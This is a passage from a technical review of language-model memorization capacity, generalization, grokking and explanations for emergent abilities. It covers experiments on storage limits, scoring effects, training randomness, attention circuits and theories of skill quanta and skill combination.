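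Later work found similar gains and losses for real facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on Wikipedia text with every mention of a person, place or other subject marked. The models learned and forgot facts throughout training, and did more of both with facts that appeared often. *LensLapse* (2026) followed a single model through 38 copies saved during training. The model learned to complete a piece of code by step 1,000, but "Tokyo" first became its top answer to a factual prompt at step 8,000. "Tokyo" was the top answer in only 10 of the 38 copies, and lost that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000.

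Chang and colleagues concluded that for a model to learn a fact, the fact must reappear before the model has forgotten the previous exposure. If the interval between exposures is too long, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. They estimated this limit by extending their forgetting curves and did not observe it directly.

Such a limit would produce a threshold frequency much like the one in Gu's theory. This threshold would also fall as models grow, provided that larger models gain more from each exposure and do not forget faster. The two explanations differ when a fact appears the same number of times but at longer intervals. Gu's ideal learner would still store it, whereas a model that forgets between exposures would do worse, as Huang's networks did.

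## Does a model start to generalize when its storage is full?

Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples of web text. The models' predictions of new text got worse until the training text outgrew their storage capacity, and then improved. One possible reason is that a model with no room to memorize individual examples has to learn what they have in common. If so, full storage could produce thresholds in skills as well as in facts. But other small models have learned general rules with most of their storage free, and a large model's training text outgrows its storage within the first one percent of training.

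### Separating memorization from generalization

A model that answers "What is 2^100?" with 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have memorized the answer or worked it out. Guessing 31 random digits takes about 103 bits, so a model that has memorized the number holds 103 bits about this one example. A model that can multiply doesn't need them. Morris and colleagues use this example to illustrate their distinction between unintended memorization and generalization. They define the first as

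unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

X is the training data, Θ is the process that produces such data, and Θ̂ is the trained model. H is uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the number of bits that someone who knows the process needs to reconstruct the training data. The second is the number they need if they also have the trained model. The difference is the information the trained model contains about these particular examples.

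The model's total information about the data is H(X) − H(X | Θ̂), and generalization is this total minus the unintended memorization. The answer to 2^100 has no uncertainty for someone who knows how to multiply, so a model that gives it has no unintended memorization of it. But a random ten-digit phone number has 33 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows how phone numbers work, so a model that predicts one must have memorized it.

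The experimenter knows exactly which process Θ produces the random strings, but nobody knows the process that produces web text, so Morris and colleagues substitute a second language model, the reference model. If the trained model gives a passage probability p and the reference model gives it probability q, the unintended memorization is log₂(p/q) bits when p is larger than q, and zero otherwise.

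The measured memorization therefore depends on the reference model. Suppose a small model's loss on a passage is 200 bits without training on that passage and 180 bits with it. A reference model of the same size, with a loss of 200 bits, gives 20 bits of memorization. A much larger reference model, with a loss of 150 bits, gives zero, although the small model has learned just as much about the passage. Morris and colleagues used both kinds. One reference model had as many parameters as the trained model but was trained on the whole dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, was the model with the lowest loss, whatever its size.

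### More text than a model can store

Morris and colleagues took text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and cut it into sequences of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates a second time after cutting the text, because 1 to 2 percent of the sequences were identical at this length.

Unintended memorization, measured against the oracle, rose with the size of the training set and then fell. Loss on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the set exceeded it. The improvement began at about 100,000 sequences, depending on the model's size. If each token carries about five bits, 100,000 sequences contain 32 million bits, which would fill a model with about 9 million parameters that each store 3.6 bits.

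Researchers call this pattern double descent. They more often see it when they enlarge a model and keep the data fixed. The results are then worst near the size at which the model can only just fit its training examples. Here the data grew instead, so for a while more training text made the models worse at predicting new text.

Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can't memorize each example separately, it has to share information between them. Addition shows how this could work. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, and each answer takes up to 7.6 bits to memorize. A rule for adding takes the same number of bits however many sums it covers. Suppose the rule takes 20,000 bits and the model has 50,000 to spare. The model can memorize about 6,500 sums. If it is trained on more than that, it can get them all right only by learning the rule.

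But from about 2,600 sums, the rule already took less space than memorizing the sums. A learner that used storage as efficiently as Gu's ideal learner would switch to the rule at that point, with more than half of its space still free. Full storage can be the trigger only if training wastes space until none is left. Morris and colleagues offer the idea only as "one theory", and they did not look inside their models for shared information.

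The fall in measured memorization is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing against either reference model produces part of the fall. When the reference is the oracle, a small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages worse than the oracle does, so those passages count as zero memorization. When the reference is the same-sized model, it and the trained model become nearly identical as the training set approaches the whole dataset, so the measured difference between them has to shrink.

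Double descent does not by itself show that a model has found a rule either. Morris and colleagues also saw it with random strings, which have no rule to find. The best possible prediction for a new random string is that every token is equally likely. A model that has memorized other strings does worse because it makes confident wrong guesses, so its loss on new strings can fall just because it becomes less confident.

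A test of verbatim recall gives better evidence of generalization on real text. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether they produced the rest. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence. Those trained on the largest datasets completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones, so nearly all their successes came from generalization.

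A 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity generalized about common English but still memorized some sequences, most of all those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized sequences contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar transition in a different kind of text generator. As the training set grew, the models' recovery rates for training sequences and new sequences converged.

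### Two meanings of "grokking"

Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. Power and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2022, used it for a different event. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The models answered the training problems almost perfectly long before they could answer new ones.

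In that original sense, grokking happens during a single training run, when a model generalizes after memorizing its training set. Morris and colleagues instead compare separate models trained on different amounts of data, and they link generalization to a failure to memorize. They cite a 2019 paper on double descent as their source for grokking.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested whether storage capacity can predict grokking in the original sense. Its models learned division modulo a prime number. With the prime 113, the training set contained half of all possible problems, or 6,328, whose answers contain about 43,000 bits. At the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, a model would need around 55,000 parameters to memorize all the answers.

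Many models above that size generalized without delay, although they should have memorized first and generalized later if capacity were decisive. Delayed generalization became consistent only in still larger models, near the size at which models memorized an equivalent set of random answers as fast as they learned to divide. Across ten primes, this size predicted the order of the sizes at which consistent delay began almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.988, but it was typically 48 percent too high.

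Storage capacity still affected how quickly a model memorized random answers, because the time required depended on the fraction of its capacity they would fill. According to the paper's fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes through the data to memorize answers that would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 for answers that would fill half. A model can therefore generalize first because memorizing would take too long, even when it has enough capacity to memorize the answers.

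### Generalizing with room to spare

The same competition appears in models that can either recall an answer or read it from their input. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave a small transformer a list of items labelled +1 or −1 and asked for the label of one of them. The model could memorize the label of every item in the training data, or learn the general method of finding the matching item in the list and reading its label. It memorized the labels when there were far fewer than 10,000 items in the training data, and learned the general method when there were far more.

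Ten thousand random labels of this kind contain only 10,000 bits. The network's feed-forward layers had at least 295,000 weights, so the switch came at about 0.03 bits per weight, far below any of the capacity estimates. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the switch depends on how fast the model memorizes relative to how fast it learns the general method. As a model memorizes, its loss falls, which leaves less error to learn the general method from. With more items, memorization takes longer, and the general method has time to develop. They add that storage could be the limiting factor in other architectures.

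Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of both limits in one model. They generated sequences from a set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. The model could memorize the processes and recognize which one had produced a sequence, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for processes the model has not seen.

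| Number of processes in training | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorized the processes |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned the general method, then switched to memorizing |
| More than about 7,000 | It learned the general method and kept it |

The lower threshold depended on how fast the model learned the general method. When Gibson and colleagues slowed that learning without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. The upper threshold seems to be a true capacity limit, although they extrapolated it rather than observing it directly. In a simplified version of the model, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognized process into predictions lowered the upper threshold tenfold. The upper threshold is therefore at least partly a limit on which functions the model can express, not just on how many bits it can store.

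In this model, generalization began with just over one percent of the number of processes that made memorization impossible, and the capacity limit determined only whether it lasted.

A model can also begin to generalize before it finishes memorizing. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), a model's accuracy on its training examples early in learning roughly equaled the sum of its accuracy on new examples and its accuracy on random material that no rule could predict. The model was therefore learning the rule and memorizing at the same time.

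### Rules and exceptions in the same model

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all of the problems in that 5 percent, although it had seen only the wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and it eventually reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly.

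The model had four layers of width 256, or about 3 million parameters in a standard design. At two bits per parameter, it could store about 6 million bits. All 40,000 answers contain at most 520,000 bits, or about 8 percent of that capacity. The model had room to memorize the whole training set, but it learned to add before doing so.

The model then memorized the exceptions by building on what it had learned. Du and colleagues could still read the correct answer from the third of its four layers for about half of the problems whose wrong answers it had memorized. One such problem was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the true sum is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this wrong answer responded to other problems much as it had before, but its activation on this one fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

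A second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The circuit for recalling memorized wrong answers seemed to contain the circuit for correct reasoning. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at recalling wrong answers, which it could in principle have stored without working out who the mentor was. The models were small and had few wrong answers to memorize, and Du and colleagues expect generalization to break down if there are too many.

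In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a learner can both generalize and memorize well. In their model, a fraction ε of the training examples have random labels, which the learner must memorize as facts, and a simple rule determines the labels of the rest. The learner isn't told which examples are which.

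A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, faces an unavoidable trade-off, because any change that fits a random label also moves its answers away from the rule. Kernel methods, which base an answer on how similar the input is to each training example, can escape it. One part of their response varies in proportion to similarity and learns the rule. The other part responds strongly only to near-copies of a training example, so it can store an exception without disturbing other answers. Farné and colleagues write the strengths of these parts as μ₁² and μ⋆². With a squared-error loss, perfect recall and the best rule learning available to these methods coincide when

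μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is 0.94 when 10 percent of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20 percent are, so a learner with more facts to store needs to devote a larger share of its response to exceptions. If the ratio is too low, the learner must forget some facts to learn the rule as well as possible. If it is too high, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

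Farné and colleagues then tested neural networks on 6,144 images. Cats and dogs had correct labels, while 1,228 cars had random ones. They trained each network, froze everything except its final layer, and refitted that layer with different settings. A four-layer network recalled every random label at the setting that best distinguished new cats from new dogs. A two-layer network with untrained features forgot many of the labels at its best setting. These networks are image classifiers, not language models, but the results show that extra capacity can help a learner store facts without preventing it from learning a rule.

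In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) got the opposite result. They trained transformers to add and subtract single digits, holding back the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They trained separate models of the same designs to state 50 capital cities. The parameter counts below are for the arithmetic models.

| Parameters | Correct answers on the held-back problems | Capitals recalled |
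|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 attempts | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

When Barron and White trained models on both tasks together, none solved the held-back problems. They conclude that a small model has to learn rules because it can't memorize. The arithmetic task is too small to establish this. Its 196 training answers contain about 830 bits, while the smallest model's 1,460 parameters could hold about 2,900 bits at two bits each. That model may have stored fewer bits per parameter, as its poor recall of capitals suggests, but it is not clear that it lacked room for the answers.

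The model's rule was also very narrow. On problems that included numbers from 10 to 19, it got no additions right and fewer than 5 percent of subtractions.

The speed of memorization could explain why the larger models failed here while Du's model learned to add. A large model can memorize 196 answers quickly, which leaves little error for it to learn a rule from. Memorizing forty thousand answers takes much longer. Barron and White's second-smallest model solved a few of the held-back additions early in training and then lost the ability, as one would expect if it was starting to learn a rule but memorized the answers first.

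### Can the transition explain thresholds in large models?

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token carries three bits, the first 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06 percent of the training text, would fill the model. Even at one bit per token, it would be full after 0.2 percent, so an ability that appears halfway through training can't be the result of the data outgrowing the model's total storage.

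The model's storage would not be full at that point either. In Morris's random-string experiments, models trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so each sequence in a set of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times. A large model trains on most passages far fewer times, and experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that it soon loses much of what it gains from a single exposure, so it may never go through a stage of memorizing all its training data.

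The transition runs in the wrong direction to explain thresholds in model size. A larger model trained on the same text has more room to memorize, so it should be under less pressure to generalize. A model trained on those 15 trillion tokens would need about 12.5 trillion parameters to come close to having enough storage for all of them, and double descent would predict the worst results on new text at about that size. But emergent abilities appear in the larger models.

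*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) offers indirect evidence on the same point. It tracked how much information models' internal representations kept about their input during training. A 7-billion-parameter model first became better at representing the output, then discarded input information and moved towards the theoretical optimum for compression. A smaller model completed the first phase but then drifted away from the optimum. If a lack of room drove compression, the smaller model should have compressed more. However, the paper measured information in models' representations of a text, which is different from information stored in their parameters.

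The idea could still hold for individual skills. A model might memorize the first few examples of a task, then learn the rule once memorizing all the examples would take too much storage. Each skill would have its own transition, which could come late if its examples were rare. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found something like this in a language model. For each of four groups of mathematical data, scores on related test questions jumped after the loss on the training examples had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. There was no single moment when the whole model switched from memorizing to generalizing.

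The model was still learning from the rest of its training text during those delays, so the jumps may not have come from the examples whose loss had levelled off. The jumps also do not show that storage for any group was full. If the loss levelled off at a low value, the model had fitted those examples, which is closer to the original meaning of grokking than to Morris's.

Late improvements do not always reflect a shift from learning facts to learning rules, either. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that models' memorization of short word sequences peaked and then levelled off or declined slightly, while their accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mainly after that peak. It attributes the gain in accuracy to the models learning to use information from longer stretches of text.

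## What else could make a skill appear suddenly?

The storage explanation is hard to check for skills such as addition, because nobody knows how many bits they take up. A sudden jump could also come from the way researchers score tests, luck in training, the difficulty of learning a circuit, or the way skills combine.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A test that requires exact answers can make a skill seem to appear suddenly even when the model improves gradually. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right about 0.1 percent of the time (0.5^10). If the probability per token rises to 0.9, that figure rises to 35 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls only from five to one.

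In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported cases of emergence arise in this way. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. With the loss in natural logarithms, the probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so for an answer of L tokens

accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

Accuracy rises later and more steeply when answers are longer. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that is right 0.1 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and appearing to lack the skill completely.

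Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Exact accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they instead counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

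They then reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the claims relied on either exact match or a score that gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. This share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a suitably strict score.

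This explanation is convincing for arithmetic in GPT-3. It requires no change inside the model beyond the steady improvement that scaling laws describe, and predictions based on it turned out to be right.

### Jumps under smoother scores

Some thresholds remain even when the score is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, to test copies of models saved during training. It measured the Brier score and the probability of the correct option as well as accuracy. All three began to improve markedly only after the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain value. The jumps in validation loss that Gu and colleagues found suggest that thresholds in learning facts also remain under a smooth score.

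*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. Because they change together, the shift is hard to attribute to the choice of any one measure. However, these measures describe how a model uses words, not how well it performs a task.

A smooth score can also hide a real jump. Suppose a model adds two 40-digit numbers and always makes a mistake at one particular carry. It gets 39 of the 40 digits right, so its average loss per digit may be low. Learning to handle that carry hardly changes the average, but it takes the model from never getting the sum right to always getting it right. A fair test of the scoring account therefore needs a continuous measure that doesn't hide the decisive token in an average.

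### Luck

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues used a measure of this kind, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. The clusters appeared in both exact accuracy and the continuous measure, so scoring did not create them.

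As models became wider or deeper, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually. But developers usually train only one large model of each size, and a single run can't show a gradual change in the odds. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is zero at 10 million parameters, 20 percent at 20 million, 40 percent at 40 million and 60 percent at 80 million. If many developers each train one model per size, 20 percent of them will first see the skill at 20 million parameters, 32 percent at 40 million, and 29 percent at 80 million. The rest will need a larger model. Each developer may report a sharp threshold, but the reported thresholds will span a factor of four or more.

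A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at the minimum of three layers, or two heads per layer, though most runs at that size still failed. Expressive capacity was therefore necessary but not sufficient. It determined the smallest model that could learn the skill, while the random seed determined whether a model of at least that size did. The experiment gives no reason to think that the smaller models had run out of storage capacity.

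The results on a second task, counting from one number to another, are even harder to reconcile with a storage limit. Over part of the range of widths, a smaller proportion of runs succeeded with wider models than with narrower ones, even though the wider models had more parameters. The runs that did succeed still got better with width.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters in language models. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all runs scored about 25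 percent or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had no cluster near zero when MMLU made up 10 percent of the text.

In the runs that scored near zero, the model had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. This threshold looks like the one Gu and colleagues found when they varied the share of biographies, but it came mainly from learning the test's format. A jump in exam scores does not by itself show that a model has just acquired the knowledge the exam tests.

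Luck can also decide which rule a model learns. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's "can" to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The researchers trained models on questions that fitted both rules and on other sentences that mostly favoured the correct one. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

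Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for limited capacity in small models and that the random seed affects which skills a model learns. If so, chance and limited storage would together affect whether a skill appears. They did not measure how much storage their models had left, so this remains a conjecture.

### Attention patterns

The circuit account explains what the lucky runs acquire. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues followed ten runs with different random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They looked for when each model became able to copy a string, complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence referred to. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy the string, but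 some smaller models never did.

For each skill, the researchers compared the first saved copy of a model that had the skill with the previous copy, usually saved 1,000 steps earlier. Between the two copies, certain attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on a few relevant tokens. For example, copying a string relied on one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy.

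To check whether these changes mattered, the researchers reran the earlier copy with some of its heads using the later copy's attention patterns. They ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right token, then replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads at once. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do nearly everything else the skill required. Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with trained attention had a similar result for the plateau in learning facts.

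A model has the same storage capacity at both steps, so extra capacity can't have made the skill appear earlier. The experiment provides less evidence about why attention changed when it did. It also doesn't identify one fixed circuit per skill. When the researchers compared the most important heads for different strings in the copying task, the overlap averaged 23 percent, which is nearly five times what random choice would give but still means that most of the heads were specific to particular strings.

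Baherwani and colleagues answer the scoring account by pointing out that the probability of the correct token jumps too. This answer is weaker than it looks, because probability is an exponential function of the loss, so a steady fall in the loss would look like a late jump in the probability. As the loss falls from ten bits to five, the probability rises only from 0.1 percent to 3 percent, but it reaches 50 percent at one bit and 100 percent at zero. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with artificial data are better evidence, because there the loss itself drops suddenly.

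### A short rule that is hard to find

In the simplest of these experiments, called the linear-map task, a model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit has its own set of three input bits, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. These sets stay the same throughout training, and the model has to discover them from examples.

Writing down the rule takes very little information. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, so naming the right three takes about 9.1 bits, and naming them for all 16 outputs takes about 146 bits. The model had one layer and about 200,000 parameters, enough to store about 400,000 bits at two bits each. It still made no progress for long stretches of training. The loss fell in sudden steps, one each time the model learned the inputs for another output. In one of these steps, two attention heads shifted together from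 nearly uniform attention to the correct inputs.

The rule is hard to find because a nearly correct guess is no better than a bad one. If a model has found two of the three inputs, the third still flips the answer half the time, so its predictions remain at chance. Training follows small improvements, and there are almost none until all three inputs are in place. A combination lock poses the same problem, because two correct digits don't open it partway. A three-digit code contains only ten bits but can take a thousand attempts to find, while a six-digit code contains twice as many bits and can take a million.

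The number of bits in a rule is a poor predictor of how hard the rule is to learn. When each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, the rule took about 218 bits, roughly 50% more than before, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. With 32 inputs, models almost always failed unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them. For 32 outputs, it takes 160 bits to specify either the one input each output depends on or the one input it ignores, but the second kind of rule falls in the range where models almost always failed.

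The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores for the correct inputs, which let the model learn even the eight-input version in under 1,000 steps. The bonus supplies the 218 bits from outside the model, but the model could store about 1,800 times that many.

A second task shows how input length can create a threshold. The model reads rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. For each example, the experimenter picks one of 256 lookup tables to set this rule. The tables contain the same amount of information however long the rows are. Models made progress on shorter rows, with longer plateaus as the rows grew, but none made progress on rows of 512 cells in 10,000 steps. A bonus for attending to the right neighbours shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length.

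These results suggest another reason why larger models acquire skills earlier. Baherwani and colleagues propose that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. In the linear-map task, a model learned quickly when they divided its width among 128 tiny heads, although dividing the same width differently adds no storage. Adding layers adds storage, but models with eight or twelve layers failed at the task, which one layer could solve. Larger models usually have more heads, so a limit on the search could easily be mistaken for a limit on storage.

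The evidence from Pythia covers only elementary skills in models below a billion parameters, and the artificial tasks depend on fixed positions, whereas many language skills also depend on what the text says. But *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) finds a similar pattern in other tasks. Its models gradually built useful internal features while their answers were still poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. They were trained on each example only once and did badly on both training and test examples before the jump, so they were not switching from memorization to generalization.

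### Skills as separate units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how average loss can fall smoothly even if skills arrive suddenly, by treating the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th most common quantum is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

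A model that has learned the first n quanta loses only on text that needs the others. Their combined frequency shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), so

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^(−α)

If each quantum takes C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C of them. The loss then follows a power law in model size with the same exponent α.

For Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. In their theory, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta, and its rarest quantum is about 12 times rarer (10^1.083) than the smaller model's rarest, but the loss falls by only 17 percent. A developer who watched the average loss would see slow, steady progress while the model acquired most of its skills.

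This agrees closely with the storage account. A model has limited room and fills it with whatever is most useful. As in Gu's theory, the exponent for the rarest item learned is one more than the exponent for the loss. The predicted factor of 12 is close to the 14 that Gu and colleagues measured for facts.

The two theories count different things. C is a number of parameters, which need not correspond to a number of bits. The difference matters in the toy experiment that Michaud and colleagues used to test their theory. They gave a simple network 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 100, were 1. The input also indicated which subtask applied, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had a rough threshold in network size, but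 the average loss fell smoothly.

Identifying three input bits out of 100 takes about 17 bits of information, so the rules for all 500 subtasks take about 8,700. The narrowest network had ten neurons and about 6,000 weights. At two bits per weight, it could have stored about 12,000 bits, enough for every rule, but wider networks still learned more subtasks. The narrow networks probably lacked enough neurons to carry out the calculations, or enough chances to find them during training. A theory in which skills compete for room can therefore predict the right pattern even when the scarce resource is not storage.

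It is uncertain whether large language models learn in discrete units, or quanta. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on many individual tokens of ordinary text across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, much as many genes affect a person's height. They concede that a smooth learning process might explain the gradual cases more simply, and that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. Because each size had only one training run, some of the sudden drops could also have been due to chance.

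The repeated runs by Baherwani and colleagues help settle that last doubt. Continuing a numbered list, a skill that Michaud and colleagues had identified as a possible quantum, appeared abruptly within individual runs. The timing varied with the seed, and the skill appeared earlier on average in larger models. The original theory doesn't predict this effect of model size, because it treats extra parameters only as extra room.

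Another problem with the theory is its account of training time, which supposes that a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. In a more recent version, from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), parameters and the amount of distinct text jointly limit the number of quanta, so training on the same text again does not supply new rare skills, however much room the model has.

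### Skills that connect

The quanta in Michaud's theory are independent, but many tasks require several skills at once. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) shows how the ability to combine skills could appear suddenly even if a model gains knowledge steadily.

In this theory, a model learns concepts from texts much as someone fills in a crossword. It can learn a concept from a text if that concept is the only unfamiliar one there. Learning it may leave another text with just one unfamiliar concept, which the model can then learn too. The number of concepts a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count, so up to this point the theory agrees with the storage account.

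The jump comes at the next stage, when the model builds skills out of concepts. Two skills are linked if enough texts connect them and the model has the simpler skills that both require. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any two skills joined by a chain of links. Under this assumption, a model that has seen arithmetic used with algebra and algebra used with physics can use arithmetic with physics.

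When links form at random, chains behave in a surprising way. While the average skill has fewer than one link, the skills form small, separate groups. Above one link, a single large group forms and soon takes in most of the others. If d is the average number of links, the share of skills in the large group is the solution of

γ = 1 − e^(−dγ)

A task that needs m skills is certain to succeed if all of them belong to the group, which has a probability of about γ^m. For a task with four skills, the formula gives these figures:

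| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large group | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Part of the steep rise comes from needing all four skills at once, the same arithmetic as in the scoring account. But the threshold at one link per skill would appear whatever score the researcher used.

A larger model stores more concepts and so can form more links, but the links also depend on the training texts, so storage alone doesn't determine where the threshold lies. In this theory, a model with ample storage would stay below the threshold if its training data rarely brought the relevant skills together. The theory assumes that model size and the amount of text grow together, as they do when a developer makes the best use of the available computation, so its threshold is really an amount of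 computation.

Under the theory, if a task draws on both basic skills and much more advanced ones, accuracy can also rise, level off, and rise again when the advanced skills connect. Scores that level off could therefore still jump again at a larger scale.

The accuracy curves in the paper come from calculations with chosen values, such as 100 levels of skill with 1,000 skills each, not from trained models. The theory leaves out training time, so it can't explain why a skill appears partway through a training run. It also assumes that a model that knows every link in a chain can follow the whole chain, which is not guaranteed for a transformer.

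### The same storage with more computation

Looped models let researchers vary a model's ability to follow such chains while keeping its storage fixed. In the biography experiments of *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter whether they ran through their layers once or four times.

The results were very different on the nested-arithmetic task, which uses modular arithmetic with 23 values. These are the percentages of correct answers on the longest expressions in each version of the task:

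| Layers | Passes through the layers | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The task requires very little stored knowledge. A complete table for one operation has 529 entries of about 4.5 bits each, or about 2,400 bits. With 16 operations, looping raised the two-layer model's accuracy from 8.4 to 96.3 percent without adding parameters, slightly above that of a 12-layer model.

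The other task combined memory with reasoning. The models learned facts, such as who a person's instructor is and who that instructor's teacher is, then answered questions that required three such facts in a row. Zhu and colleagues varied how many of the possible questions the models saw in training. Six-layer models that ran through their layers two or four times needed fewer example questions than the same model without loops. With 120,000 different questions, models with more loops also learned faster and ended with better scores. Ordinary transformers need very many examples to learn to answer such questions, which counts against the assumption that a model can automatically follow any chain of linked facts.

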